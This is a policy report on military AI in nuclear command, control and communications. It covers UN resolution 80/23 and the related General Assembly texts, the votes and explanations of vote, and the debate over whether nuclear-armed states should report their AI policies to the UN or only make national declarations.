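# Reporting to the United Nations on Military AI and Nuclear Weapons Systems

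## AI in nuclear weapons systems, and what transparency and verification mean

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, links, people and procedures that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and send or withhold the order. All nine nuclear-armed states have some form of it. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises five of them as "nuclear-weapon States", also known as the P5: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other four are India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. NC3 has used computers since the late 1950s, and several of the nine states are now considering newer kinds of artificial intelligence for it. Outsiders know little about these plans. In December 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 urged the nuclear-weapon States to publish their policies on AI in NC3, which raises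 the questions of what a government could usefully say and whether anyone could check it.

A government could truthfully say that it has had AI in NC3 for half a century, or that it has none, depending on what it counts as AI. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, distinguishes rule-based programs from deep learning. A rule-based program follows written instructions, such as how to respond to a particular radar return. It copes well with inputs its programmers foresaw and badly with others. During the Cold War, such programs helped to plan the logistics of launch orders and to target and guide missiles. A deep-learning model, the kind behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, is instead trained by adjusting billions of numerical parameters until its outputs fit a large set of examples, and nobody can fully trace how it gets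 from input to output.

### One warning, from sensor to order

The American system is by far the best documented, though its boundaries are hard to define. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe a patchwork that grew over decades without anybody designing it as a whole. It must always deliver the President's launch order and never let a weapon go off without one, and these demands are in tension. Other states have different arrangements. In India, for example, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, as Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*.

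When a long-range missile leaves a silo in Russia, infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within minutes, and radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and elsewhere then track it. The system automatically raises an alert if a signal passes a preset threshold, which is an older form of automation. A deep-learning classifier might sort the signals faster by learning to distinguish launches from harmless events across many streams of sensor data, and Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to take on this job. It is less clear whether any state has fielded such a classifier. Su and colleagues found numerous nuclear-armed states exploring AI for early warning, but found nothing yet that links it directly to the warning systems those states are building.

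In American practice, two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar, must detect a threat before an alert goes to command centres such as the one in the Pentagon, where officers compare it with other sources. Software already merges the raw feeds and calculates trajectories, likely points of impact and time to arrival. AI could extend this by combining radar tracks, satellite images and intelligence reports into one picture. It could also help to tell real warheads from decoys, a use that American modernisation efforts are exploring, according to Saltini and colleagues. But if one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, a flaw in that model can corrupt both, making the two-sensor rule less protective than it seems. Experts from the P5 states who took part in the exercises behind Saltini (2023), *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, wanted separate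 warning systems that would not rely solely on the same AI data sources.

If the warning passes these checks, the President joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and other advisers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). A missile from Russian territory would arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in perhaps half that. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) reports that, because everyone else in the chain uses some of this time, analysts estimate the President would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide.

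Command centres already have software that lays out options and their consequences. This is decision support, which sorts, predicts or recommends for a human who makes the decision. Saltini and colleagues foresee AI that would continually generate and re-rank strike options as new intelligence comes in, but their evidence is thin. They rely on the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The Atlantic Council's *Modernizing Space-Based Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2024) quotes a passage from the review that includes the phrase in a list of NC3 functions and does not mention AI.

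The President alone makes the decision. Advisers can advise him, but must then transmit and carry out whatever he orders. Nothing on the public record shows a nuclear-armed state handing this decision to a machine, and some governments have pledged not to.

A launch order goes out as an Emergency Action Message to silos, bombers and submarines. Very-low-frequency transmitters send one-way messages to submerged submarines, and aircraft can relay messages if an attack has knocked out the ground stations. Once a human has decided to launch, pre-programmed software composes the authenticated message. AI could route messages through the surviving links or monitor the network for intruders. There is at least some evidence for the second use. When War on the Rocks asked analysts to revisit their 2024 arguments two years later, they cited cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications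 (NC3) as an example of work that is progressing. The rest is more speculative. Saltini and colleagues think a data link that BAE Systems is developing for the US Navy is likely to use AI, but acknowledge that the company does not explicitly mention it.

Crews then carry out the order. Guidance was automated early, and AI could extend that automation to recognising targets or steering an uncrewed vehicle past defences. The best-known candidate for such uses is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle that Russia is allegedly developing.

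Public sources give firmer evidence of what armed forces intend than of what they have installed. In February 2025 Saltini could find no official source that specifically linked American use of AI to nuclear weapons systems. The next month US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, gave AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) a section in its annual statement to Congress for the first time. Its commander, General Anthony Cotton, called AI "central" to modernising NC3, including for data processing and decision support, and said that human judgement would remain the final authority. Britain's defence ministry said in 2025 that it was researching the risks of AI in sensitive applications. In December 2024 the head of Russia's missile forces said that even the AI being introduced for some routine operations was not yet "fully studied and worked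 out".

Saltini and colleagues go further and judge it highly likely that the integration of advanced models is already under way, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the American nuclear weapons laboratories. But those laboratories design and maintain warheads rather than run the warning network, and the companies have announced research and risk evaluation. Analysts in War on the Rocks say that nuclear AI is for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, behind planning, intelligence analysis and back-office work. That seems closer to the evidence, but it is only partly reassuring, because planning and intelligence software can influence a nuclear decision without being part of NC3.

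### AI that launches and AI that informs

If an AI system could launch nuclear weapons itself, no person would be in a position to refuse. The nearest historical case is the Soviet Perimeter system of the 1980s, which was built to send a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, even Perimeter left the last step to a small crew of officers. Su and colleagues report a general belief that no autonomous nuclear system is in operation today. An AI system that informs leaves the decision with a person but shapes what that person knows about whether a sensor reading is a missile, how many missiles there are, and which responses look feasible. Nearly all the uses in the chain above are of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues that agreement on keeping launch decisions human overshadows this harder problem,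 because AI may give leaders false confidence in the information in front of them.

The difference also explains why "human control" is ambiguous. The term generally means that people can understand, direct and stop a system, but states differ on whether it covers only the decision to launch or also the work that informs that decision and carries it out. Under the narrow reading, a government can let software do everything up to the President's conference call and still meet its commitment to human control.

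Weapons outside NC3 can also create nuclear risk, as a strike in May 2025 shows. During that month's fighting, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan, and one of the targets was the Nur Khan air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. The missiles carried conventional warheads, and their guidance and target recognition, which reportedly used AI, were not part of any state's NC3. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said afterwards that his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile was nuclear.

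AI may not have been central to this incident. Su and colleagues take the detail about the guidance from a commentary by a Pakistani research centre, the adviser had his own reasons to stress the danger, and a missile with older guidance on the same course would have posed the same problem. The case does show that a report confined to NC3 would have left this missile out. That is why the wider term "nuclear-related systems" is used, covering NC3 and whatever feeds it or depends on it, including early-warning sensors, intelligence analysis, conventional command software and delivery platforms. The drawback is that most American NC3 systems also serve conventional missions, which specialists call entanglement, so a state that reported on everything nuclear-related would be reporting on a good part of its armed forces.

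The risks are much the same wherever the software sits in the chain. A model can present a false answer as certain, and there have been few nuclear crises on which to train or test one. Older automation failed too. In 1983 the Soviet Oko warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. An officer today might find it harder to overrule a system with a better record than Oko's. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output in place of one's own judgement, adds to that difficulty, although in Saltini's 2023 exercises there were also leaders who trusted the AI mainly when it agreed with them. An intruder could corrupt the training data or the sensor feed, and a cyber operation meant only for spying may look to its victim like preparation for an attack. Faster processing could give leaders more of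 the thirty minutes in which to think, but that advantage disappears if rival forces speed up as well, or use the gain to launch before the incoming warheads land.

### A missile test, announced, observed and inspected

Diplomats use several terms for the ways a state tells others about its forces, and the terms overlap enough to cause confusion. A hypothetical missile test helps to distinguish them.

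A transparency measure is any arrangement by which a state gives others information about its forces, policies or activities. One kind is a declaration, a state's own statement of a fact or a policy, such as a policy paper saying that it test-fires its long-range missiles only with dummy warheads. Another is a notification, which concerns one particular event and comes shortly before or after it. For example, two days before a missile test, a state might send its neighbours the date, the launch site and the area of ocean where the warhead will fall. If a state had no tests in a given year and reports this, it has filed a nil report. If it sends nothing, other states cannot tell whether it had no tests, forgot to report or chose not to.

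If the neighbours had agreed to send such messages before every test, so that none of them would mistake a test for an attack, the notification would also be a confidence-building measure (CBM), an agreed and usually voluntary step meant to reduce mistrust and misunderstanding between states. Transparency measures and CBMs only partly overlap. A government that publishes a defence white paper on its own initiative is being transparent without any agreement, and a rule that keeps two navies a safe distance apart may build confidence without disclosing anything.

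With only a declaration to go on, others have to take the state's word. Verification means gathering independent evidence to find out whether a declaration is true or a commitment has been kept. For example, a neighbour's satellites and radars can confirm the date, location and flight path of a declared missile launch, but not what was in the nose cone. To check that, inspectors would have to examine the missile before the launch, and the state would have to let them in. Because each method can settle only some claims, calling a declaration "verifiable" is not very informative without specifying which claim is at issue and what evidence could bear on it.

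AI in nuclear weapons systems is hard to verify. Heat sensors and radar cannot detect software in a command post, and Saltini notes that there is no simple way to verify even the basic claim that humans have the final say. A declaration about AI may still be useful, because it puts a government on record and lets its own officials and allies hold it to the text. But a declaration is not verification, and most of the proposals for reporting to the UN concern declarations.

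### The UN bodies

Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote in the General Assembly. The UN Charter allows the Assembly only to discuss disarmament and make recommendations about it, so a resolution that "urges" states to publish a policy creates no legal duty, even for the states that voted for it. The Security Council can make binding decisions, but each of its five permanent members has a veto.

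Draft resolutions on weapons go first to the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, to which every member state belongs. The committee debates and votes in October and early November, and the full Assembly then votes on the same texts, usually in December. The speeches in which delegations explain their committee votes are often the best public evidence of why a government supports or opposes a text.

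In the NPT review process, a separate cycle of meetings, the parties examine how well everyone is carrying out the treaty. The cycle leads up to a review conference, normally held every five years. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block the final document, as Russia did in 2022. The P5 face questions from states that have renounced nuclear weapons most directly in this process. The other nuclear-armed states have no obligation to account for themselves there, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

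When the UN General Assembly asks for states' views or data, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), part of the UN Secretariat, writes to governments, then collects and publishes their replies. It followed this procedure for lethal autonomous weapons in 2024. UNODA sent out a diplomatic note, France replied in May, and by July the Secretary-General had issued a report that also contained replies from China, Russia, Britain and the United States. Those replies were mostly definitions and opinions. UNODA can send a reminder to a government that does not answer, but it has no general power to make a government answer or to check what it has written.

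## The case for reporting to the United Nations

Six governments without nuclear weapons (Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico) proposed that nuclear-weapon States tell others how they keep AI under control. Mexico led the effort and began consulting other delegations in July 2025. The six submitted a draft to the First Committee in October, and ten more governments, including Brazil, Indonesia and Ireland, then joined as sponsors, according to the draft's catalogue entry, the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The General Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 80/23 on 1 December. The resolution was the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in NC3, as Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* notes.

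### Why states without nuclear weapons want to know

Neither the resolution nor Mexico's speech introducing it uses the phrase "right to know", but the argument for such a right is fairly easy to reconstruct. It begins with the harm to countries outside the conflict. If a false alarm led to a nuclear war, the fallout and the breakdown of trade and food supplies would reach them too. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have already experienced something like this. The Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons in Kazakhstan for forty years, and Britain and the United States tested theirs on islands that now belong to Kiribati, without giving the people who lived there any say. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made transcript, records that Kazakhstan and Kiribati introduced a draft on help for the victims of nuclear use and testing in the same weeks of 2025.

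AI strengthens the argument because it can change the danger without any outward sign. A new type of missile eventually shows up in satellite photographs, test flights or budgets, but a new model in a warning network may be invisible to outsiders, and its operators can retrain it in weeks. The sponsors' preamble lists the familiar dangers, including lost decision time, intrusion and false outputs, any of which could contribute to an unintended launch. The government of Malta cannot estimate how likely such a launch is unless the nuclear-armed governments tell it where they use AI and under what rules.

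The claim that nuclear-armed states owe Malta an answer rests on a moral principle, that those who impose a serious risk on others should account for how they manage it. Most people accept this for a chemical plant or a dam near a border. Non-nuclear parties to the NPT can also appeal to fairness, since they have given up nuclear weapons and let international inspectors check their nuclear material. The sponsors also have a precedent in the final document of the Assembly's 1978 special session on disarmament, which their preamble recalls. Under that document, all states, not only nuclear-armed ones, should consider proposals for preventing nuclear war. Russia's delegate disagreed in the committee, saying that such discussions belong primarily among states that have nuclear weapons.

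The principle would presumably entitle Malta to know only what bears on the danger. If a government published the weaknesses of its missile classifier, an attacker could use them to fool the classifier, and the same bystanders would be worse off. The sponsors accept this and included an exception for national security.

The resolution may not request the information that other governments need. To judge the risk, an outside government would want to know whether one model processes both the satellite and the radar data, how the armed forces tested it, and what officers do when they disagree with it. A published policy that humans stay in control would not provide any of this information. The argument for reporting therefore justifies requesting more than the resolution does, and the sponsors seem to have asked for less to win votes.

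Even a bare policy could have some value. Australia voted for the draft even though it relies on the American nuclear deterrent. Its delegate told the committee that the text sends a "demand signal" about human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that other countries continue to expect openness about nuclear doctrine. Publishing a policy may also have an effect inside a government, which has to adopt the policy first. Its defence ministry, foreign ministry and nuclear commanders would have to agree on a text, and might discover that they disagree about whether "control" extends to warning software. This effect seems plausible but has not yet been shown.

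### What the four paragraphs ask for

In paragraph 1 of the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of NC3 systems, with or without AI, until all nuclear weapons are gone. This is strong wording for a body that can only recommend, and its scope is wide. The preamble cites two other statements on human control. In November 2024 China and the United States affirmed human control "over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the work before and after the decision. France and Britain's wording is broader and covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". Paragraph 1 is closer to the French and British wording because it concerns whole systems.

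The Assembly did not define control or oversight, however. In a January 2026 commentary published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Mennesson and Harjani list the meaning of both words among the unanswered questions. A cautious government could read paragraph 1 as requiring an officer to check every output of a warning classifier, while a less cautious one could read it as requiring only that someone be able to switch the classifier off.

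The request for reporting is in paragraph 2, where the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon States to adopt and publish national policies that commit them to keeping human control and oversight of any NC3 system that contains AI. The policies should also commit them to ensuring that no such system will "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. Because the policies should "operationalize" these commitments, a government would have to go beyond a one-sentence pledge and point to something that puts it into practice, such as a rule for designers, a test standard or a training requirement for officers.

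The Assembly then asks the same states to "voluntarily inform relevant forums" about their policies and the mechanisms for carrying them out, "without prejudice to national security". On the ordinary reading, the security exception applies only to this second step, so a government could cite it to withhold details from a forum but not to avoid publishing a policy. In practice, each government will decide for itself what it can disclose without harming national security.

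Paragraph 2 omits much of what a reporting system needs, including a clear statement of who should report. The term "nuclear-weapon States" normally means the five that the NPT recognises, but the resolution neither defines the term nor mentions the NPT. On 30 October 2025 the delegates of India and North Korea both described their countries to the First Committee as nuclear-weapon States. If the term means the five, the other four nuclear-armed states are not asked to report. If it means all nine, the Assembly has given those four a title that many of its members refuse them. The request also applies only to states "that have not yet done so". China, France, Britain and the United States could each cite the declarations quoted in the preamble as evidence that they already have. The request does not cover allies that host parts of a nuclear system, such as Denmark, which hosts an American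 radar in Greenland.

The Assembly also left the content of a report largely open, providing no form, list of questions or definition of AI. A report from a nuclear-armed state that it counts none of its NC3 software as AI would be among the more informative that could be submitted under paragraph 2. Such a state would otherwise appear to have nothing to publish, since the policies concern systems that contain AI.

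The phrase about initiating decisions is also ambiguous. Automatic alerts in the American warning system can already set off the calls that end with the President, and whether software has then "initiated" a decision depends on where one thinks the decision starts. The report also excludes everything outside NC3, including conventional missiles and the software that chooses their targets. According to RSIS, Pakistan argued that the text missed risks beyond NC3. Egypt voted in favour but told the committee that the dangers run through the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons and are real, not just "possible" as the title says.

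The Assembly also set no deadline or interval for publication, and it did not ask for an update when a state installs a new system. A government that published a policy in 2026 could still claim in 2040 to have done what the Assembly urged, regardless of what it had added to its command posts since.

The "relevant forums" to be informed could be almost any meeting on disarmament. Paragraph 3 refers to treaty meetings, regional forums and the "disarmament machinery", the UN's term for the First Committee, the UN Disarmament Commission and the Conference on Disarmament. A few sentences in a speech at any of these might count as informing them. The most obvious treaty meeting, the NPT review conference, failed to reach consensus in May 2026, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

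The Assembly also did not ask the Secretary-General to collect anything, so the resolution does not instruct UNODA to write to governments, remind them or publish what they send. Mexico's delegate presented this as an advantage, and stressed that the draft would cost nothing and proposed no mechanism or new process. That was sensible in 2025, when, as *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) reports, the UN was short of cash and delegations had to weigh the expense of every text they put forward. But even if a government does everything in paragraph 2, a researcher might not find the result, because nobody has the job of keeping it.

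In paragraph 3, on what states might do together, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for "common understandings" and for confidence-building and other measures that would keep humans in control, but gives no examples. A yearly exchange of national reports or a seminar would qualify. The measures must stay within the existing mandates of the bodies concerned, so the paragraph gives none of them a new task. Switzerland voted for the draft, but its delegate said that the text did not set out concretely how the follow-up should proceed and neglected what is specific to human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), another machine-made transcript.

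The only follow-up the sponsors secured is paragraph 4, which placed the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 81st session, in autumn 2026, as a separate item under "General and complete disarmament". The sponsors can use that item to propose what the first text lacks, such as a deadline or a recipient. RSIS considers this platform for further talks the resolution's main achievement, given that nobody expected the Assembly to constrain the nuclear-armed states directly.

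### Who voted for it

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 118 to 9 in the full Assembly, again with 44 abstentions, with the Central African Republic joining the opponents. China, India and Pakistan abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, so no government that could fulfil the request supported it. Their reasons for withholding support ranged from Russia's view that the text was premature to the Western complaint that it ignored the benefits of AI.

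On the same day the Assembly voted on a resolution about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for states that join it. That resolution received 119 votes in favour, almost exactly as many as the AI resolution, but 45 against, five times as many. Japan, which depends on American nuclear protection, voted against the ban resolution in the committee but only abstained on the AI resolution, saying that the AI text needed a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland abstained on the ban resolution and voted for the AI one. Some governments that will not support a ban on nuclear weapons are apparently willing to ask, or at least to let others ask, how nuclear-armed states control them.

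The sponsors made concessions to gain this breadth of support. Egypt's delegate regretted that the text had lost a considerable part of its ambition during the consultations and that the nuclear-weapon States still did not support it. Switzerland praised Mexico for narrowing and balancing the draft and gave this as one reason for its vote. The concessions probably won support from states in the middle, but they did not change the position of any state from which the sponsors want information. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian research institute ORF, also describes the resolution as a cautious step, limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

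### The wider debate on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea lead a separate Assembly discussion of military AI in general, which shows how such a discussion goes when nuclear command is not the subject. Their first text, resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on AI in the military domain, apart from autonomous weapons, and to report back. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for it, only North Korea and Russia voted against, and six abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. Resolution 80/23, by contrast, does not instruct any official to gather and publish replies.

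The Secretary-General's report, document A/80/78, appeared in June 2025. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. A year earlier, 73 states had replied to a similar request about autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have better-developed positions on autonomous weapons than on military AI. If they are right, many governments may have had little to say about military AI because they had not yet worked out a policy, which would also limit what they could put in a report.

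The states identified eleven priorities for further talks, one of which was to consider transparency and confidence-building measures. This is less than a register or a regular exchange of national policies, and it does not commit any state to submit anything. The other priorities include data governance, capacity-building and shared definitions. None of the eleven mentions nuclear weapons, although the Secretary-General's mandate did not exclude them. In his own conclusions, he urged every state that has nuclear weapons to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision to use them. He also encouraged states to consider transparency and confidence-building measures at the regional and subregional levels.

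Russia voted against resolution 79/239 but still sent a contribution for the compilation, which its delegate later called substantial, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). This offers advocates of reporting some encouragement, because it shows that a state may reply to a request it voted against. But Russia used its reply to set out its position on the whole initiative, and a government may be willing to send the UN its opinions and still refuse to describe its command systems.

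The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58, the second text on this track, on the same day as 80/23. The vote was 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, after the First Committee had approved the text by 163 to 5, also with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States opposed it. The United States had supported the 2024 text, but its delegation now warned of a path towards central control of AI.

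France and Britain opposed 80/23, the nuclear text, but voted for 80/58 and co-sponsored it. Pakistan, which abstained on 80/23, also co-sponsored 80/58. These three governments evidently have no objection in principle to discussing military AI at the UN, but they declined to support a text on nuclear command in the form Mexico proposed. The United States and Russia opposed both texts, so changing the wording of 80/23 would probably not be enough to win their support.

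The main new element in Resolution 80/58 was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. The Dutch delegate described the approach as gradual and said states would define its endpoint together as their understanding grew. Russia's delegate doubted that the meeting would add much. He said that states could hold the same conversation in an existing UN body at no extra cost, and that the draft did not settle the status of any final report. The second objection deserves attention regardless of the first, because an exchange without an agreed record leaves little to follow up.

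The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026, and the United States did not attend. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that most of the discussion concerned conventional operations. Experts described systems such as Maven, which American forces had used that year to help identify targets in Iran. Some participants warned that AI in nuclear command could lead to escalation, and many insisted that humans must make any decision on nuclear use. Participants suggested remedies ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary pledges and information sharing, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed anything binding, and most participants thought further consultations would be useful. South Korea's ambassador proposed that governments spend the following months considering next steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn.

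Voluntary reporting was suggested in Geneva, but as one idea among many and mainly for conventional forces. In resolution 80/23 the Assembly asked for information about nuclear command but did not specify where governments should provide it. The Geneva exchanges gave them a place to share information for three days, but on a different subject, and one of the two largest nuclear powers stayed away. The sponsors of the nuclear resolution could try to link this request to the Geneva process, for instance by asking the Secretary-General to compile national policies on AI in NC3 as he compiled views on military AI. But they would risk bringing the opposition to 80/23 into a process that has so far kept France and Britain involved.

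### Whether reports make nuclear weapons look acceptable

Some of the strongest doubts about reporting come from people who want to abolish nuclear weapons. They worry that a nuclear-armed state could publish a careful policy on AI, with test standards and a human check at every stage, and then present itself as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons. It could count the document as progress without having dismantled a single warhead. Diplomats also have limited time, and debating the wording of human control leaves them less of it to discuss reductions.

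Several governments voiced this worry in the First Committee in autumn 2025, though about other texts. Equatorial Guinea objected that a Japanese resolution on nuclear disarmament seemed to divide nuclear-armed states into legitimate and illegitimate ones, and said that no nuclear weapons are responsible or acceptable. South Africa complained that the same resolution gave the nuclear-weapon States a free pass, and warned against agreements that aim at restraint instead of reduction. Egypt similarly feared that a proposed expert group on verification could become a distraction or a pretext for delay. India's delegate used the label these governments distrust, telling the same committee that his country was a responsible nuclear-weapon State and that this status was not for others to grant.

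The sponsors wrote their reply into the resolution. Its first preambular paragraph reaffirms that the total elimination of nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, and a later one affirms that measures to reduce nuclear risk "are not a substitute for nuclear disarmament". Paragraphs 1, 2 and 3 all include the phrase "pending the total elimination", so they are hard to read as rules for keeping the weapons indefinitely. Mexico's delegate told the committee to understand the whole text in that light. The six original sponsors have some credibility on this point because all of them have joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Equatorial Guinea co-sponsored the AI draft even though it disliked the word "responsible".

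At least part of the disarmament movement accepts the reply. Bjertén and Varella, who write for the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, called the resolution an important step and saw the votes of the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies as a sign of grave danger.

The reply is a convincing defence of asking for reports. An accidental launch would kill the same people whether disarmament talks were thriving or had stalled, and disarmament will take many years even if it goes well. If governments stopped asking how AI is used in nuclear systems, outsiders would know less about the weapons, which would be no less legitimate. The reply offers less protection against misuse of the reports. The Assembly controls the wording of its preamble, but it cannot stop a minister from presenting a national AI policy as evidence of good faith on disarmament.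 States without nuclear weapons would have to contest such claims each time. It would help if they questioned the information in each report instead of thanking the sender for a concession.

The voting record also counts somewhat against the objection. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the invitation, whereas one would expect them to welcome it if a report to the UN were an easy way to look responsible. RSIS reads the opposition of four of the five NPT nuclear-weapon States as an attempt to guard against expectations that even a non-binding text can create. That suggests they see a UN report as a burden. They may also want the credit but prefer to earn it with declarations that they word and time themselves.

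## The case for national declarations without UN reports

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear weapons, but none of them voted for resolution 80/23. China, India and Pakistan abstained, while France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. Israel and North Korea, which have made no known pledge of this kind, also voted against it. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists no explanation of the vote from either country.

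Most of the seven think a government can keep humans in control, and say so publicly, without reporting to the UN. Their delegates gave some of their reasons while explaining votes on other resolutions, so working out who objected to what takes some care.

### Human control is already policy

France, Britain and the United States come closest to making this argument. In France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), which the French delegate read out for all three on 31 October, they objected only that the draft did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their "long-standing commitment" to human control. They seem to imply that this commitment made the resolution unnecessary, though they did not say so outright. India also told the committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and then explained why it had abstained.

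The case for national declarations is reasonable because a government knows its own chain of command and can word a promise its officers can keep. A national policy also binds those officers, which a General Assembly resolution cannot do. If a government votes for a resolution requiring control and oversight of every NC3 system, it may later have to explain why its automatic alerts do not breach the resolution.

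The sponsors asked for national policies in the governments' own words. A government that already has a policy of human control could publish it and add a page on how it carries the policy out, which should take little work. The argument would be stronger if governments had made their existing policies public in any detail, but most public pledges are a single sentence long.

The complaint about benefits is partly fair. India shared it, telling the committee that AI could improve NC3 and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. But Australia and Switzerland also wanted the text to include more about the benefits, and they voted in favour. The complaint is a reason to amend the text, but it does little to explain three votes against.

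One of the separate votes on parts of the draft suggests another motive. According to Reaching Critical Will, the committee voted 101 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to approve the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. That paragraph mentions neither risks nor benefits, so the seven governments that opposed it, whose names are not in the tally, apparently did not want the Assembly to return to the subject.

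### Command systems are too sensitive for the General Assembly

Russia's delegate wanted to keep talks on the nuclear uses of AI mainly among nuclear-armed states because the subject was "extremely sensitive", according to the United Nations transcript. He also thought it counterproductive to separate the subject from strategic stability, the wider balance that is supposed to leave no side with a reason to strike first.

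He did not elaborate, but he probably reasoned that how far Russia automates its warning network depends on what it fears from American conventional missiles, missile defences and cyber forces. By that reasoning, if Russia described its command software while the United States said nothing about those forces, Russia would reveal its response to a threat without learning any more about the threat.

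The resolution's security exception already lets governments withhold technical details, and an adversary would probably gain little from a sentence about who must approve a launch. Within months of voting against the resolution, Russia itself made a general statement of this kind in its national report to the 2026 NPT review conference. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, reviewed in July 2026, quotes the report in machine translation, with Russia saying it ensures that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons".

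Discussion among nuclear-armed states, which Russia would prefer, has also made little progress. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, noted that the five NPT nuclear-weapon States jointly sponsor a dialogue between experts and young scholars. The dialogue began in 2009 and did not cover AI and nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to put human control into practice.

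Russia's delegate also called the draft premature. He said states do not agree on what AI is or what human control means, so any commitment would be "speculative" and open to many interpretations. India asked for more deliberation because states lack a common understanding of the concepts. Both are right about the lack of agreement, but the objection applies equally to a pledge that a government makes on its own, including Russia's promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement. A report might even help, because a government could use it to state what it means by AI and by control.

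Agreeing on common definitions could take a long time, partly because of Russia's own position. In its reply to the Secretary-General's request for views on military AI, Russia opposed using "meaningful human control" and several similar terms in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. States would probably struggle to reach the shared language that Russia considers necessary if they cannot start from the terms already in use.

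### UN talks could lead to central control of a technology

The United States made this argument about resolution 80/58, the wider text on military AI. Arms Control Today reports that its delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The delegation also said that trying to determine the future of AI at the UN would stifle innovation and be a "gross violation of national sovereignty", as quoted by Bjertén and Varella. The United States opposed both resolutions, so it may well have voted against the one on nuclear command for the same reason, but it did not raise this concern in its joint statement with France and Britain.

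Opponents of UN reporting fear that a request for views will lead to a meeting, then to standards, and then to a demand that the Pentagon justify its software to diplomats from rival states. The Assembly's work on military AI has grown, from a request for views in 2024 to three days of talks in 2026. So far this has added discussion but no control, since neither resolution gives a UN body the power to approve, inspect or forbid anything.

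The United States faces the embarrassment of refusing the same request every autumn. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate asked sponsors of nuclear resolutions in general to submit them only every two or three years, to avoid "the same contentious votes every year".

Pakistan also has nuclear secrets to protect, and it wants the UN to do more. In its reply to the request for views on military AI, Pakistan argued that the UN should be central to any international response because initiatives elsewhere exclude some states and lack formal legitimacy. It proposed regular assessments by the Secretary-General and a catalogue of military AI capabilities and risks, based on information that governments volunteer. It suggested that a working group could later negotiate a UN register of military AI applications if necessary, but it preferred to use existing bodies for now.

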